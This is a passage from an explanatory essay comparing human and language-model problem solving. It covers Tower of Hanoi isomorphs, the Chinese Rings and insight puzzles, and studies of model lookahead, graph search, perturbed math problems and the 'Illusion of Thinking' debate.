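Another explanation is that a problem is harder when its rules contradict what people know about the actions in the story. One of the 1985 isomorphs concerns three circus acrobats, who weigh 700, 200 and 40 pounds and jump between the tops of three flagpoles, where they stand on one another's shoulders. In the normal version, a bigger acrobat may not stand on a smaller one. In the reversed version, a smaller acrobat may not stand on a bigger one. Jean Pretz, Adam Naples and Robert Sternberg, in a chapter of Davidson and Sternberg's *The Psychology of Problem Solving* (2003), report that people took significantly longer over the reversed version. The two rules are equally long and require the same comparison, but people would expect the normal rule anyway, while the reversed rule contradicts what they know about acrobats.

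Pretz and her co-authors also describe work by Clément and Richard (1997), who argued that the hardest isomorphs are those in which solvers have to give up their first understanding of the action and find another. This could happen when the action is changing a globe's size. Someone who thinks of the change as growth may assume that a small globe has to become medium before it can become large, though the rules don't require this. Like the Tower of Hanoi solver who thought that a disk could move only to the next peg, this person sees a single line of states, and needs eight moves instead of the five shown in the table.

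The two explanations overlap, since a rule that fits what people know is also easier to remember, but they suggest different remedies. If the difficulty is memory, storing the rules outside the solver's head should help. More memory may not be enough if the solver has a mistaken idea of the action, because that idea has to change.

### Putting the rules into the objects

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tried storing the rules in the objects themselves. They told 18 students a story about a restaurant with strange customs, where a waitress has to rearrange three items in front of three customers. She may move one item at a time, may move only the largest item from a pile, and may put an item only where it will be the largest. Each student solved three versions:

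- **Oranges on plates.** Nothing stops the solver from breaking any of the rules, so the solver has to remember all three.
- **Donuts on poles.** Nobody can pull out a donut from under another one, so the poles enforce the rule about the top of the pile.
- **Full cups of coffee.** The stack enforces the same rule, and a small cup would spill the coffee in a larger one, so the cups enforce two rules.

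The oranges took the longest. They were reliably harder than the coffee in time, moves and errors, but the donuts and the coffee did not differ reliably. Nobody broke a rule that the objects enforced. The coffee may also have revealed part of the strategy. Students put the smallest item in its final place before the medium one in 16 of the 18 coffee games, compared with 11 for the oranges and 10 for the donuts.

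In two further experiments, Zhang and Norman changed the search space by using between one and four rules. With only the one-at-a-time rule, a solver has six moves in every state, about twice as many as usual. But the shortest solution drops from seven moves to two, and this version was the easiest. Even after the researchers divided the times by the length of the shortest solution, the hardest version took up to ten times as long as the easiest. The extra moves were shortcuts, like the theorem that helped the Logic Theorist.

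A fourth rule removed six of the 27 states and made the shortest solution eight moves long. When students had to remember every rule, the four-rule version was no harder than the three-rule version. When the rules were built into the objects, the four-rule version took longer. Zhang and Norman suggest that students with a full memory could not plan and followed the few moves available, so the extra constraint did not hurt them. That explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, but the results show how the same change to a search space can affect people differently depending on what else they have to remember.

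Better displays help with the monsters too. According to *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate a display directly solved the Monster Change problem in half the time others needed with paper and pencil. This twofold difference is as large as the original gap between the two monster problems. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave 37 people twelve problems in each of three isomorphs. Although all three had similar screens, Monster Move was still the hardest and the ordinary Tower the easiest. They attributed this to how many of the rules a person can work out from the display, and a uniform interface does not make a story's rules any more visible.

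People also got faster from one isomorph to the next, though only two of the 37 could accurately say what the puzzles had in common. Nayigizente and Richard (2000), in *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem*, found that practice on a Move problem gave people no advantage on their first attempt at a Change problem and a clear advantage only by the third. They suggest that people had to work out the order of the subgoals again, as if the problem were new, even though the two problems have the same map.

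### A puzzle that is almost a single path

The Chinese Ring puzzle is an old mechanical puzzle in which the player has to free a row of interlocked rings from a long loop. It has practically no branching, whereas the Tower has some. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The Chinese Rings Puzzle* gives two rules. The ring at the right-hand end can go on or off at any time. Any other ring can go on or off only if the ring just to its right is on and all the rings further right are off. Even with so little choice of moves, people have taken up to ten hours to solve it.

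Kotovsky and Simon studied the puzzle and its isomorphs in *What makes some problems really hard* (1990). One isomorph, Balls and Boxes, appears on a computer screen as a row of five balls in five boxes, and the player has to get all the balls out. A ball can move in or out only when its box is open, and the boxes open and close according to the ring rules, which the player does not know. Reber and Kotovsky (1997), in *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving*, report that people usually solve it in five to ten minutes. They attribute the difficulty of the metal version to people's trouble working out what counts as a move. In Balls and Boxes, an open lid shows which moves are legal.

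Five balls, each in or out of its box, give 32 states. In all but two states, the player can move exactly two balls, the rightmost one and the one just to the left of the rightmost ball still in its box. After the first move, one of the two always undoes the previous move. The states therefore form a line, with the goal at one end and the start 21 moves away from it. The only real decision is which way to go first. A player who chooses wrong and never turns back reaches the far end after ten moves, has to turn around, and finishes after 41. By the measure in the section on extra branches, the player needs a lookahead of 11 at the start and none after that.

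A player who chose the first move at random and then never undid a move would need 31 moves on average. One who chose every move at random would need 861. Reber and Kotovsky's students averaged 74 when they had no extra memory task, excluding four who seem to have made the problem harder for themselves.

People do far better than chance but still go back and forth on a path with no forks, because they judge their progress by counting the balls that are out. Five states have just one ball left in its box, and they lie 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 moves from the goal, 31 being the greatest distance possible. To continue toward the goal from the state 15 moves away, a player has to put three balls back over the next five moves, and many players turned around there.

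In Reber and Kotovsky (1992), *Learning and Problem Solving Under a Memory Load*, a simple model shows how hill climbing and a dislike of undoing moves pull against each other:

1. Give a move 1 point if it takes a ball out and −1 if it puts one in.
2. Subtract a penalty if the move undoes the previous one.
3. Add some random noise to each score and make the move with the higher score.

Suppose the player has just put a ball in and now has to put in another. The model scores going on as −1 and going back as 1 minus the penalty. With a penalty of 2 the scores are equal, and the model turns back half the time. With a penalty of 6, it goes on about 92 percent of the time. To represent learning, Reber and Kotovsky let the penalty grow with each move. People turned back in 14.2 percent of cases where the model predicted they would, and in 9.7 percent of cases where it predicted few reversals.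 The difference is real but modest, so the model captures only part of why they turned back.

The students also had to listen to a stream of letters and remember the last one, two or three. The more letters they had to remember, the more moves they needed on their first solution. On their second, they were much faster, and the memory load made no difference. Reber and Kotovsky concluded that the load slows learning how the puzzle works but does not interfere with using what one has learned.

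The students found it hard to say what they had learned. Most ended their first solution with a run of about 18 moves without a mistake, nearly the whole distance from start to goal. Yet when they wrote down how to solve the puzzle, 58 of 76 descriptions scored 2 or less on a scale from 1 to 5, and none scored 5. Only one student advised against undoing the last move. On the second attempt, most went back to exploring before they made another clean run. The students seem to have improved without knowing how, which is awkward for a theory that relies on what people say while they think.

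### Problems in which people search the wrong space

In Balls and Boxes, the player can solve the puzzle by choosing between the moves on the screen. Insight problems are harder to describe as a choice between available moves because the solution may lie outside the solver's problem space. Pretz and her co-authors give the example of someone who empties a jug of lemonade and a jug of iced tea into the same vat, yet the two drinks do not mix. A person who pictures two liquids could search indefinitely without finding the answer, which is that both drinks are frozen.

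In the nine-dot problem, the solver has to connect a three-by-three square of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. One solution runs along the top row and past the last dot, then diagonally down and to the left through two dots to a point below the left-hand column, up that column, and diagonally across the square. People usually keep their lines inside the square, although the problem doesn't require it and no solution exists there. This assumption is only part of the difficulty. When Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people in 1981 that they would have to go outside the square, most still failed. Going outside the square makes the solution possible, but it also allows a great many other lines that do not work.

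Günther Knoblich, Stellan Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, used false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make the equation true by moving one stick. The solution is always one move deep, so trying every stick in every place would soon turn it up. Here are three examples:

| False equation | Solution | What has to change |
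|---|---|---|
| IV = III + III | VI = III + III | A number |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | The plus sign |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | The idea that an equation has one equals sign |

People find the first kind easy and the third hard. Knoblich and colleagues attribute this to assumptions people bring from ordinary arithmetic. People expect the numbers in a sum to change but rarely think of turning a plus sign into an equals sign. On their view, a solver who gets stuck has to relax such an assumption or break up a familiar shape, such as an X, into separate sticks. Either change gives the solver a new problem space, in which the solution may be obvious.

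James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle (2001), in *Information Processing and Insight*, argued that ordinary search could explain much of the difficulty of the nine-dot problem. In their account, solvers draw whichever line covers the most new dots and check whether they are still on course to cover the rest. Drawing around the edge of the square covers three dots, then two, then two more, which leaves two dots per remaining line each time. This seems manageable until the fourth line leaves one dot uncovered. The correct solution also covers three, two and two dots with its first three lines, so solvers who measure progress this way get no warning until the fourth line and have little reason to look for a different kind of line before then.

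In both accounts, people get stuck and then look for something new, but the accounts differ on why people get stuck. The nine-dot problem is a poor test between them because both can explain why people fail at it. Gary Jones (2003), in *Testing Two Theories of Insight*, compared them on a parking-lot puzzle like Rush Hour, where players may make as many moves as they like. To solve it, players had to move their own car before its way out was clear. Jones found some support for both accounts, but results from changed versions of the puzzle suggested that the need to drop an assumption better predicted how people did. One puzzle cannot settle the question for insight in general, and solvers may well monitor their progress to find out when to drop an assumption.

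It is also unclear how much insight problems differ from ordinary ones. *What makes an insight problem?* distinguishes three ways of defining them: by the solver's experience, by the change in the solver's concepts, and by the processes involved. Under the first definition, solvers feel no closer to the answer until it suddenly arrives. Kotovsky, in the closing chapter of Davidson and Sternberg, describes an experiment in which he and Michelle Fahey filmed 32 people solving such problems. Many produced the solution before announcing that they had it. The delay averaged 26, 63 and 23 seconds on the three problems, and some people took three or four minutes. People who had just produced the answer often still rated themselves as far from it. Kotovsky points out that people working on ordinary problems also wait for ideas, and concludes that there is no firm line between the two kinds.

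### Searching for a representation

Simon and Newell knew that finding the right problem space can be the hard part. In *The Problems with Problem Solving*, Ohlsson (2012) granted that heuristic search is still the best account of how people tackle unfamiliar problems but called it seriously incomplete. Like earlier critics, he objected that it does not explain where problem spaces come from. He added that it does not explain where strategies come from either.

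Craig Kaplan and Simon addressed this question in *In Search of Insight* (1990), using a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. Solvers must say whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares, can cover the board. Most people start placing dominoes, but there are far too many arrangements to try. A domino always covers one black and one white square. The missing corners are the same color, leaving 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work.

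Kaplan and Simon described the switch from placing dominoes to counting colors as another search, this time for a better way to represent the problem. This search also needs heuristics, and they proposed noticing what stays the same across failed attempts. For example, an attempt that gets 30 dominoes onto the board always leaves two squares of the same color. To test the idea, they gave some people a board with blank squares and others a board with the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares, which made the pairing much easier to notice. People with the bread and butter board solved the problem much faster.

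This partly answers Ohlsson's criticism, since it names a heuristic and shows that a board designed to help that heuristic helps people. But while an experimenter can draw all 27 states of the Tower and say how far a solver is from the goal, nobody has a list of all the ways to represent a checkerboard, or a measure of how far "place some dominoes" is from "count the colors". The theory therefore cannot use the size, branching and depth of this second search to predict how long a solver will take. Knoblich and colleagues could predict which equations would be hard without such a list or measure, by asking how deeply ordinary arithmetic relies on the assumption that a solver has to give up.

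## What happens to language models when branches are added or a known solution is closed?

People took longer and made worse first moves when extra branches looked promising, and they were slow to find a new method when an old one was no longer the best. Researchers have tested language models with both changes, usually on problems that a program can generate or that need only a few words changed. A result can be out of date within a year because models improve quickly, so the dates of the models matter as much as the scores.

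An early result on branches came from Abulhair Saparov and He He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2023). As Rameshkumar and colleagues summarize it, the models were good at individual deductions but failed to plan whole proofs when several deductions were available at a time. According to Saparov and colleagues, the models also sometimes made mistakes or invented facts after a wrong turn. Such a model is like the solver who never goes back, taking legal steps but choosing poorly between them.

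### Searching without writing anything down

A language model produces its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that choose each word by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. A model that writes no intermediate steps has to do all its searching for the next word in one pass through the stack.

Saparov and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn to search. They gave small transformers a shuffled list of one-way links between numbered points, along with a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on a path to the goal. The networks had six layers and trained on 883 million examples, each with up to 41 points.

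Performance depended heavily on the training examples. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where a solver rarely has to look more than two steps ahead, did badly at lookaheads as small as 5. Another network, trained on graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common, got nearly everything right. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Training went much the same way when the researchers wrote each link as a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

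The successful networks worked on every point in the graph at once instead of searching breadth-first or depth-first. For each point, the network builds a record of the other points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these records. If the record for point 1 includes point 3, and the record for point 3 includes point 5, the next layer can add 5 to the record for point 1. A record can double in size at every layer, so a few more layers allow a much longer search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which a transformer with k layers looks 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is 3 steps for four layers and 33 for eight.

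The construction proves that suitable settings of the network exist, but training may not find them. Saparov's group trained eight-layer networks 14 times for each graph size, and fewer attempts succeeded as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not succeed any sooner.

The researchers also trained networks to carry out a depth-first search one written step at a time. This made the task easier to learn, but the networks still had difficulty with larger graphs. The researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce robust search, though they acknowledged that much larger models might behave differently. Their networks were tiny compared with commercial ones and were trained only on graphs.

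### A shortcut that training rewards

Some of these failures come from how the models are trained. In 2024 Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan published the path-star task, which reduces search to a single choice. Several arms of equal length lead out from a start, and the model gets all the links in random order. It has to write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the choice of arm is difficult, because every later point has just one link leading onward. Models with standard training chose the right arm no more often than chance.

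Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, explains how this happens. Suppose the correct arm runs from the start, 29, to the target, 2, as 29 → 12 → 6 → 59 → 2. In standard training, the model predicts each point after seeing all the correct points before it. Once it has seen 12, it can find 6 by looking up one link, and then find 59 the same way. Only the first choice, 12, requires planning, since the model has to work back from 2 to find it. Nearly all the feedback in training therefore rewards looking up links rather than planning.

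Frydenlund then hid some of the earlier points during training. A model that has to predict 6 without having seen 12 can work back from 2 to 59 to 6, which is most of the steps needed to find 12. With this small change, the models learned the task, which they had previously failed even on a graph with nine points. They struggled again when the arms became longer or more numerous. The original failure is therefore weak evidence that transformers cannot plan.

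Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star-shaped graphs to measure how far ahead a model can plan in a single pass. They asked only for the first point on the right arm, and they trained each model on arms of a single length, so that it could not learn on short arms and build up from there. The longest arms on which the models did better than guessing were these:

| Model | Training | Length of arm |
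|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | From scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) and Qwen 3 32B (2025) | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | None, only a few worked examples | 7 |

Larger models were much better at handling more branches. The small transformer failed on ten arms of length three, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a model thousands of times larger, solved them perfectly. Model size helped much less with longer arms. No model that Xu and colleagues trained could learn even two arms of length six, which make a graph of only 13 points, compared with 31 for ten arms of length three. As with human puzzle solvers, the size of the search space was a poor guide to difficulty.

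Models that had learned on shorter arms could sometimes solve longer ones when tested, up to a length of eight. This suggests that discovering the method was harder than carrying it out. It may explain why the networks in Saparov and colleagues' study reached much longer lookaheads, since they trained on short and long searches together and could extend a method that already worked.

The limit applies only to searching in a single pass. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the path backward from the target, the models solved arms of length twenty after twenty rounds of adjustment. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, so the figure of seven does not measure how well it plans in normal use.

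### What a model holds about the paths it does not take

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model considered any of the branches it didn't take. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for evidence of this in the internal activity of small transformers they had trained. Each graph contained two correct paths from start to goal and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with either. They compressed the model's activity just before it began to answer into a short code, then measured how much this code had in common with codes for the correct path the model did not choose and for the decoy.

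When the paths had four points, including the start and goal, the models' activity held six to eight times as much information about the correct path they didn't choose as about the decoy. With six points, it held only 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. The activity therefore reflected more than the answer the models gave, though less clearly for the longer paths. The measure covers only problems the models solved, and it can't show whether they compared the two correct paths or only marked both as connected to the goal.

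The researchers also measured how much information the activity held about later steps. In an artificial language where each word depends mostly on its neighbors, it held only a fifth as much information about the word ten places further on as about the next word. In the graph task, information about later points stayed high. In the shorter version, the models held more information about the second point between start and goal than about the first, perhaps because they were working back from the goal. How far a model looks ahead seems to depend on what its training task requires. These models were small and did not write out their reasoning, so the results may not apply to commercial models.

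### Long searches in reasoning models

Reasoning models can write down as many steps as they need, within a generous limit. In October 2025, Rameshkumar and colleagues tested models on the popular graph test with an average lookahead below 2. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 found a correct path 99 and 96 percent of the time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which are not reasoning models, did so 75 and 79 percent of the time. The researchers therefore built a much harder test of 2,220 problems, the Deep Reasoning Dataset. They avoided puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, whose solutions can be too long for a model to write out in full.

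In each problem, the start has 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches of about equal length, only one of which leads to the goal, and the lookahead ranges from 2 to 800. Each graph comes in two versions:

- **Graph version.** The model sees a list of numbered links and has to write out the whole path.
- **Proof version.** Each link becomes a sentence about a person, with invented words in place of the numbers, and the model has to name only the next step of the proof.

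In one proof problem, Fae is "inesam", and the model has to prove that she is "detmi". Everyone who is inesam is also "appddi" and "imuack". Being appddi leads only to being "moeodf", while being imuack leads to being detmi. The model should therefore conclude next that Fae is imuack. It can't use the meanings of the invented words to choose this step, so it has to look two steps ahead.

The models were GPT-4o (August 2024), o3-mini (January 2025), DeepSeek V3 (March 2025), o3 (April 2025) and DeepSeek R1 (May 2025). o3 attempted only some of the problems because it was expensive to run.

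| | Graph version | Proof version |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed | Lookahead of about 100 to 200 | Lookahead of about 16 to 32 |
| Effect of more branches | Earlier collapse | Lower score from guessing |
| Accuracy after the collapse | About zero | Near chance with 2 or 4 branches |

The models without reasoning training failed even sooner. On the graph version, o3 found 10 percent of the paths at lookaheads of 300 and 512 with two branches, and none with more.

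On the proof version, accuracy settled at about 50 percent with two branches and 25 percent with four. Picking a branch at random would do equally well, so these scores don't show that the models searched successfully. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on some of the long problems, where it gave answers of fewer than ten words or pieces of words. Rameshkumar and colleagues think it was guessing more often. Guessing doesn't help on the graph version because the model has to write the whole path.

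The two versions are isomorphs because they have the same points and links. As with the monster problems, the harder materials caused trouble much earlier, even though the proof version asked for only one step of the answer.

These results don't separate the effect of branches from that of length. A problem with B branches and a lookahead of L has at least B × L points, so a graph with 16 branches and a lookahead of 100 is as large as one with two branches and a lookahead of 800. Adding branches therefore also lengthens the list of links to read. Nor does it make the work of an exhaustive search grow explosively. Nearly all the choice in these graphs comes at the start, so doubling the number of branches roughly doubles the work.

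The researchers also gave the models chains of up to 1,536 points with no branches. The models did better on these than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still fell sharply as the chains got longer. When the links were listed in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect. Long chains were therefore hard because the models had to find each next link in a long, shuffled list, even though they never had to choose between paths.

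The reasoning traces are consistent with these results. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 traces in which R1 had wrongly concluded that there was no path, all from graph problems with a lookahead of at least 300. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a necessary link that was in the list. In 5, it had missed a link leaving the start, and therefore a whole branch, and in 2 it had invented a link. A trace could contain more than one error. After overlooking a link on the right branch, R1 typically made no further mistakes, explored a wrong branch to its end and reported that there was no path. In another 20 traces, R1 gave a wrong path instead, and 16 of these contained an invented link.

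A model that rarely overlooks a link can still fail most long searches. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of overlooking the link it needs at each step, and never notices when it does. It will complete a 20-step path 82 percent of the time, a 100-step path 37 percent, and a 300-step path 5 percent. The formula is the same pᵈ that applies to a solver who never goes back, but here p is the chance of finding the next link instead of the chance of choosing the right branch.

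Rameshkumar and colleagues measured several large datasets to see how often problems this deep occur. In a graph of facts from Wikidata, only about 1% of pairs of points had a lookahead above 100. Half the proofs in a mathematical collection had more than about 16 lines, and the models' accuracy on the proof version began to collapse at around that lookahead. The comparison is loose, because a line of a real proof contains many clues that the invented words were designed to remove.

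### How quickly the 2025 results date

The models in the Deep Reasoning Dataset study are now at least a year and a half old, so the points at which they collapsed don't describe the models of late 2026. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test of 300 pencil-and-paper logic puzzles, suggests how quickly models have improved. GPT-4o and o1 solved almost none of the puzzles, and o3 solved 3 percent. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 6 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 percent. With reasoning switched off, Opus 4.6 solved one puzzle in 300.

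Newer models can still show a steep fall in accuracy, but on harder problems. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how GPT-5, released in August 2025, did on ten kinds of puzzle, with five examples of each kind at each of four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 solved all 50 of the trivial puzzles, 38 of the easy ones, 33 of the normal ones and 4 of the hard ones. Neither test varied the number of branches while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show whether newer models still fail sooner when there are more branches.

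### When the usual method no longer works

Luchins had people practice a recipe for solving water-jug problems, then gave them one that the recipe could not solve. Language models get similar practice from their training text, which contains many textbook problems and their solutions. An experimenter can therefore test them by changing a few words of a well-known problem so that the usual solution fails.

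Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, did this with 279 of the hardest problems from a popular collection of competition mathematics. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each. In the simple variant, the old method still works but gives a different answer. In the hard variant, the wording is almost as close to the original, but the old method fails. These are the scores, in percent, of five of the 18 models, all from February 2025 or earlier:

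| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94 | 95 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92 | 91 | 78 |
| o1-preview | 88 | 88 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 62 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 | 58 | 39 |

The three reasoning models, at the top of the table, did about as well on the simple variants as on the originals, so new numbers alone did not make the problems much harder for them. All five models did much worse on the hard variants. Part of this drop comes from the more advanced mathematics that the hard variants need, rather than from habit. Huang and colleagues therefore examined a sample of the wrong answers, and attributed about 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, which included applying the old method without checking that it still worked. These percentages are rough because they judged only 20 errors.

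In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting next to one another. There are 120 ways to choose them and 10 that work, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which is true for a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes noted the new conditions, reduced them to "all three sit together", and answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and this mistake accounted for 30 percent of its wrong answers.

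The researchers also showed the models the original problem and its solution before the hard variant, which is close to what Luchins did. The large commercial models then solved many problems they had previously got wrong, but failed many they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was less than five percentage points.

A model can also keep using the difficult solution after a problem becomes easier. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes "unpuzzles", famous puzzles with a small edit that makes the answer obvious. In one about locker doors, Google's Gemini gave the original answer, 10, to both versions. The puzzle writers were told to check that large models still got the edited version wrong, so the collection shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) covers 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and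 reports that models often reproduced stock solutions that no longer fitted.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer models and compared them with people, using 30 riddles with the trick removed from each. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times, and 100 people each answered six questions.

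| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 85% | 51% |
| 100 people | 51% | 81% |

People missed the trick in half of the real riddles but usually noticed when an altered riddle had none. The models were better at finding tricks but worse at noticing when there was none, and in 91 percent of their errors on the altered riddles they had looked for a trick. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones, though the drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually switched to a literal reading.

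To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of each real riddle and asked it to continue. Some models could reproduce up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to answer the altered version correctly. This resembles the Einstellung effect that Luchins found in people.

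An important limit of the comparison is that the models answered without extended reasoning, whereas the people had as long as they liked. A model that writes out its steps might work out that four people caught four fish, but Fascendini and colleagues did not test whether this would remove the effect.

### A short insight or a long search

Many brainteasers, like the tennis club's question about its tournament, can be solved by a long search or a short insight. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) examined how models solved 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles that were among the hardest on a puzzle website. The strongest model, o3 from April 2025, solved 80 percent of the mathematical puzzles and 68 percent of the logical ones when asked only to work step by step. On the 50 hardest of each kind, it solved 66 percent of the mathematical puzzles and 50 percent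 of the logical ones.

The researchers counted a solution as brute force if it worked through the possibilities until one fitted, and as creative if an idea made most of that work unnecessary. Every model used brute force on some puzzles for which the website gave a creative solution. Stronger models did this less often, and so did models given a hint or told to reason rigorously. But the researchers had o3 classify the solutions, including its own, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

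One puzzle shows how missing an insight can add work. The solver has to find a six-digit number, and the longest clue involves the sum of the number and five rearrangements of it, such as moving every digit one place to the left or swapping the two halves. According to the clue, the first and last digits of the sum are the last two digits of the number, in some order. The solver can avoid tedious addition by noticing that the six versions together put every digit in every position once, so the sum is always 111,111 times the total of the digits. For 416723, whose digits add up to 23, it is 2,555,553.

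According to another clue, the number's last two digits form the sum of its digits. Together, the two clues reduce the long calculation to checking whether the two digits of that sum add up to less than ten. The website's solution starts with the long clue, leaving only a few candidates to check. By contrast, o3 saved the long clue until last, built a much longer list of candidates, and tested each one by writing out the six numbers and adding them. Han and colleagues suggest that the model judged the clue by its length. Hill climbing fails in a similar way when a move would help more than it appears to.

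In both of Han's sets of puzzles, models were more likely to use brute force when they could not accurately summarize the human solution. They may therefore use brute force more because they can't find or follow the insight than because they favor search. People sometimes do the same, as when they start placing dominoes on the checkerboard.

More recent models solve many puzzles of this general kind. *Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) tested models on 255 puzzles written by people, with hints. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 75 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, at around 85 percent. These scores count correct answers, so they do not show whether a model found the insight or tried every possibility.

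## Do reasoning models fail at searching or at keeping track of the state?

DeepSeek R1 sometimes overlooked a link it needed, and models had trouble with long chains even when there were no branches to choose between, so a model can fail without choosing badly. State tracking means keeping an accurate record of the current state through a long series of moves. A solver who tracks badly makes illegal moves or plans from a position that no longer exists, while one who searches badly may know the position and still take the wrong branch or go around in circles. Much of the evidence for telling these failures apart comes from a dispute that began in June 2025 over four puzzles.

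### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, gave language models puzzles that they could make larger one piece at a time, and a simulator checked every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi. The others were these:

- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them, and have to change sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other color, but it can never move back.
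- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs and three people for more.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving one top block at a time.

The main models were o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The Claude and DeepSeek models allowed a comparison with and without reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero.

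| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each color | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World, n blocks | Grows roughly in line with n | About 30 blocks |

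As they neared the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of room left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution method in the prompt, which for the Tower was the usual recursive procedure of moving the smaller disks aside as a pile. The models failed at about the same number of disks as before. If they had failed because they could not find the solution, the procedure should have helped a great deal.

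They found the same with Checker Jumping, but that result is harder to interpret because the method they supplied was a depth-first search, so a model following it still has to search. Only the Tower result shows that models fail even when they don't have to search.

### A long puzzle without choices and a short one with them

The Tower allows about three moves in each state, but a solver who knows the method can make all 255 moves for eight disks without considering alternatives. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a rule that determines every move in advance. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1 gives the disk to move. The first place from the right means the smallest disk, the second place means the second smallest, and so on. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it belongs to the third-smallest disk. Each disk always goes around the pegs in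 the same direction, which determines where it lands.

River Crossing has no such rule for small boats. With three pairs and a boat for two, there are nine legal first crossings: any one actor, any two actors, or any actor with their own agent. Sending one actor alone is useless, because that actor has to bring the boat back. Later, as in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, people who have already crossed have to return.

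Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With ten disks, it often made about a hundred correct moves before its first mistake. On the three-pair river-crossing puzzle, which takes 11 moves, it typically made its first mistake by about the fourth move.

The size of the search space cannot explain this. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of ways to place n pairs and a boat as 2²ⁿ⁺¹, which is 128 for three pairs, and the safety rule allows only 44 of them. The five-disk Tower has 243 states. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models had seen fewer large river crossings in their training text. That may well be true, but the crossing with three pairs and a boat for two is a version of an old puzzle about jealous husbands. A simpler explanation is that the models already knew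 how to solve the Tower and had to search for a solution to the crossing.

### The replies

Replies came within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections.

The most damaging criticism was that some of the crossings had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the study included these cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

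Another objection was that full answers could be too long for the models to write out. Lawsen estimated that each move of the Tower takes about ten tokens, or pieces of words, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens runs out of room at around 12 or 13 disks. Models also cut their answers short on purpose, and one wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

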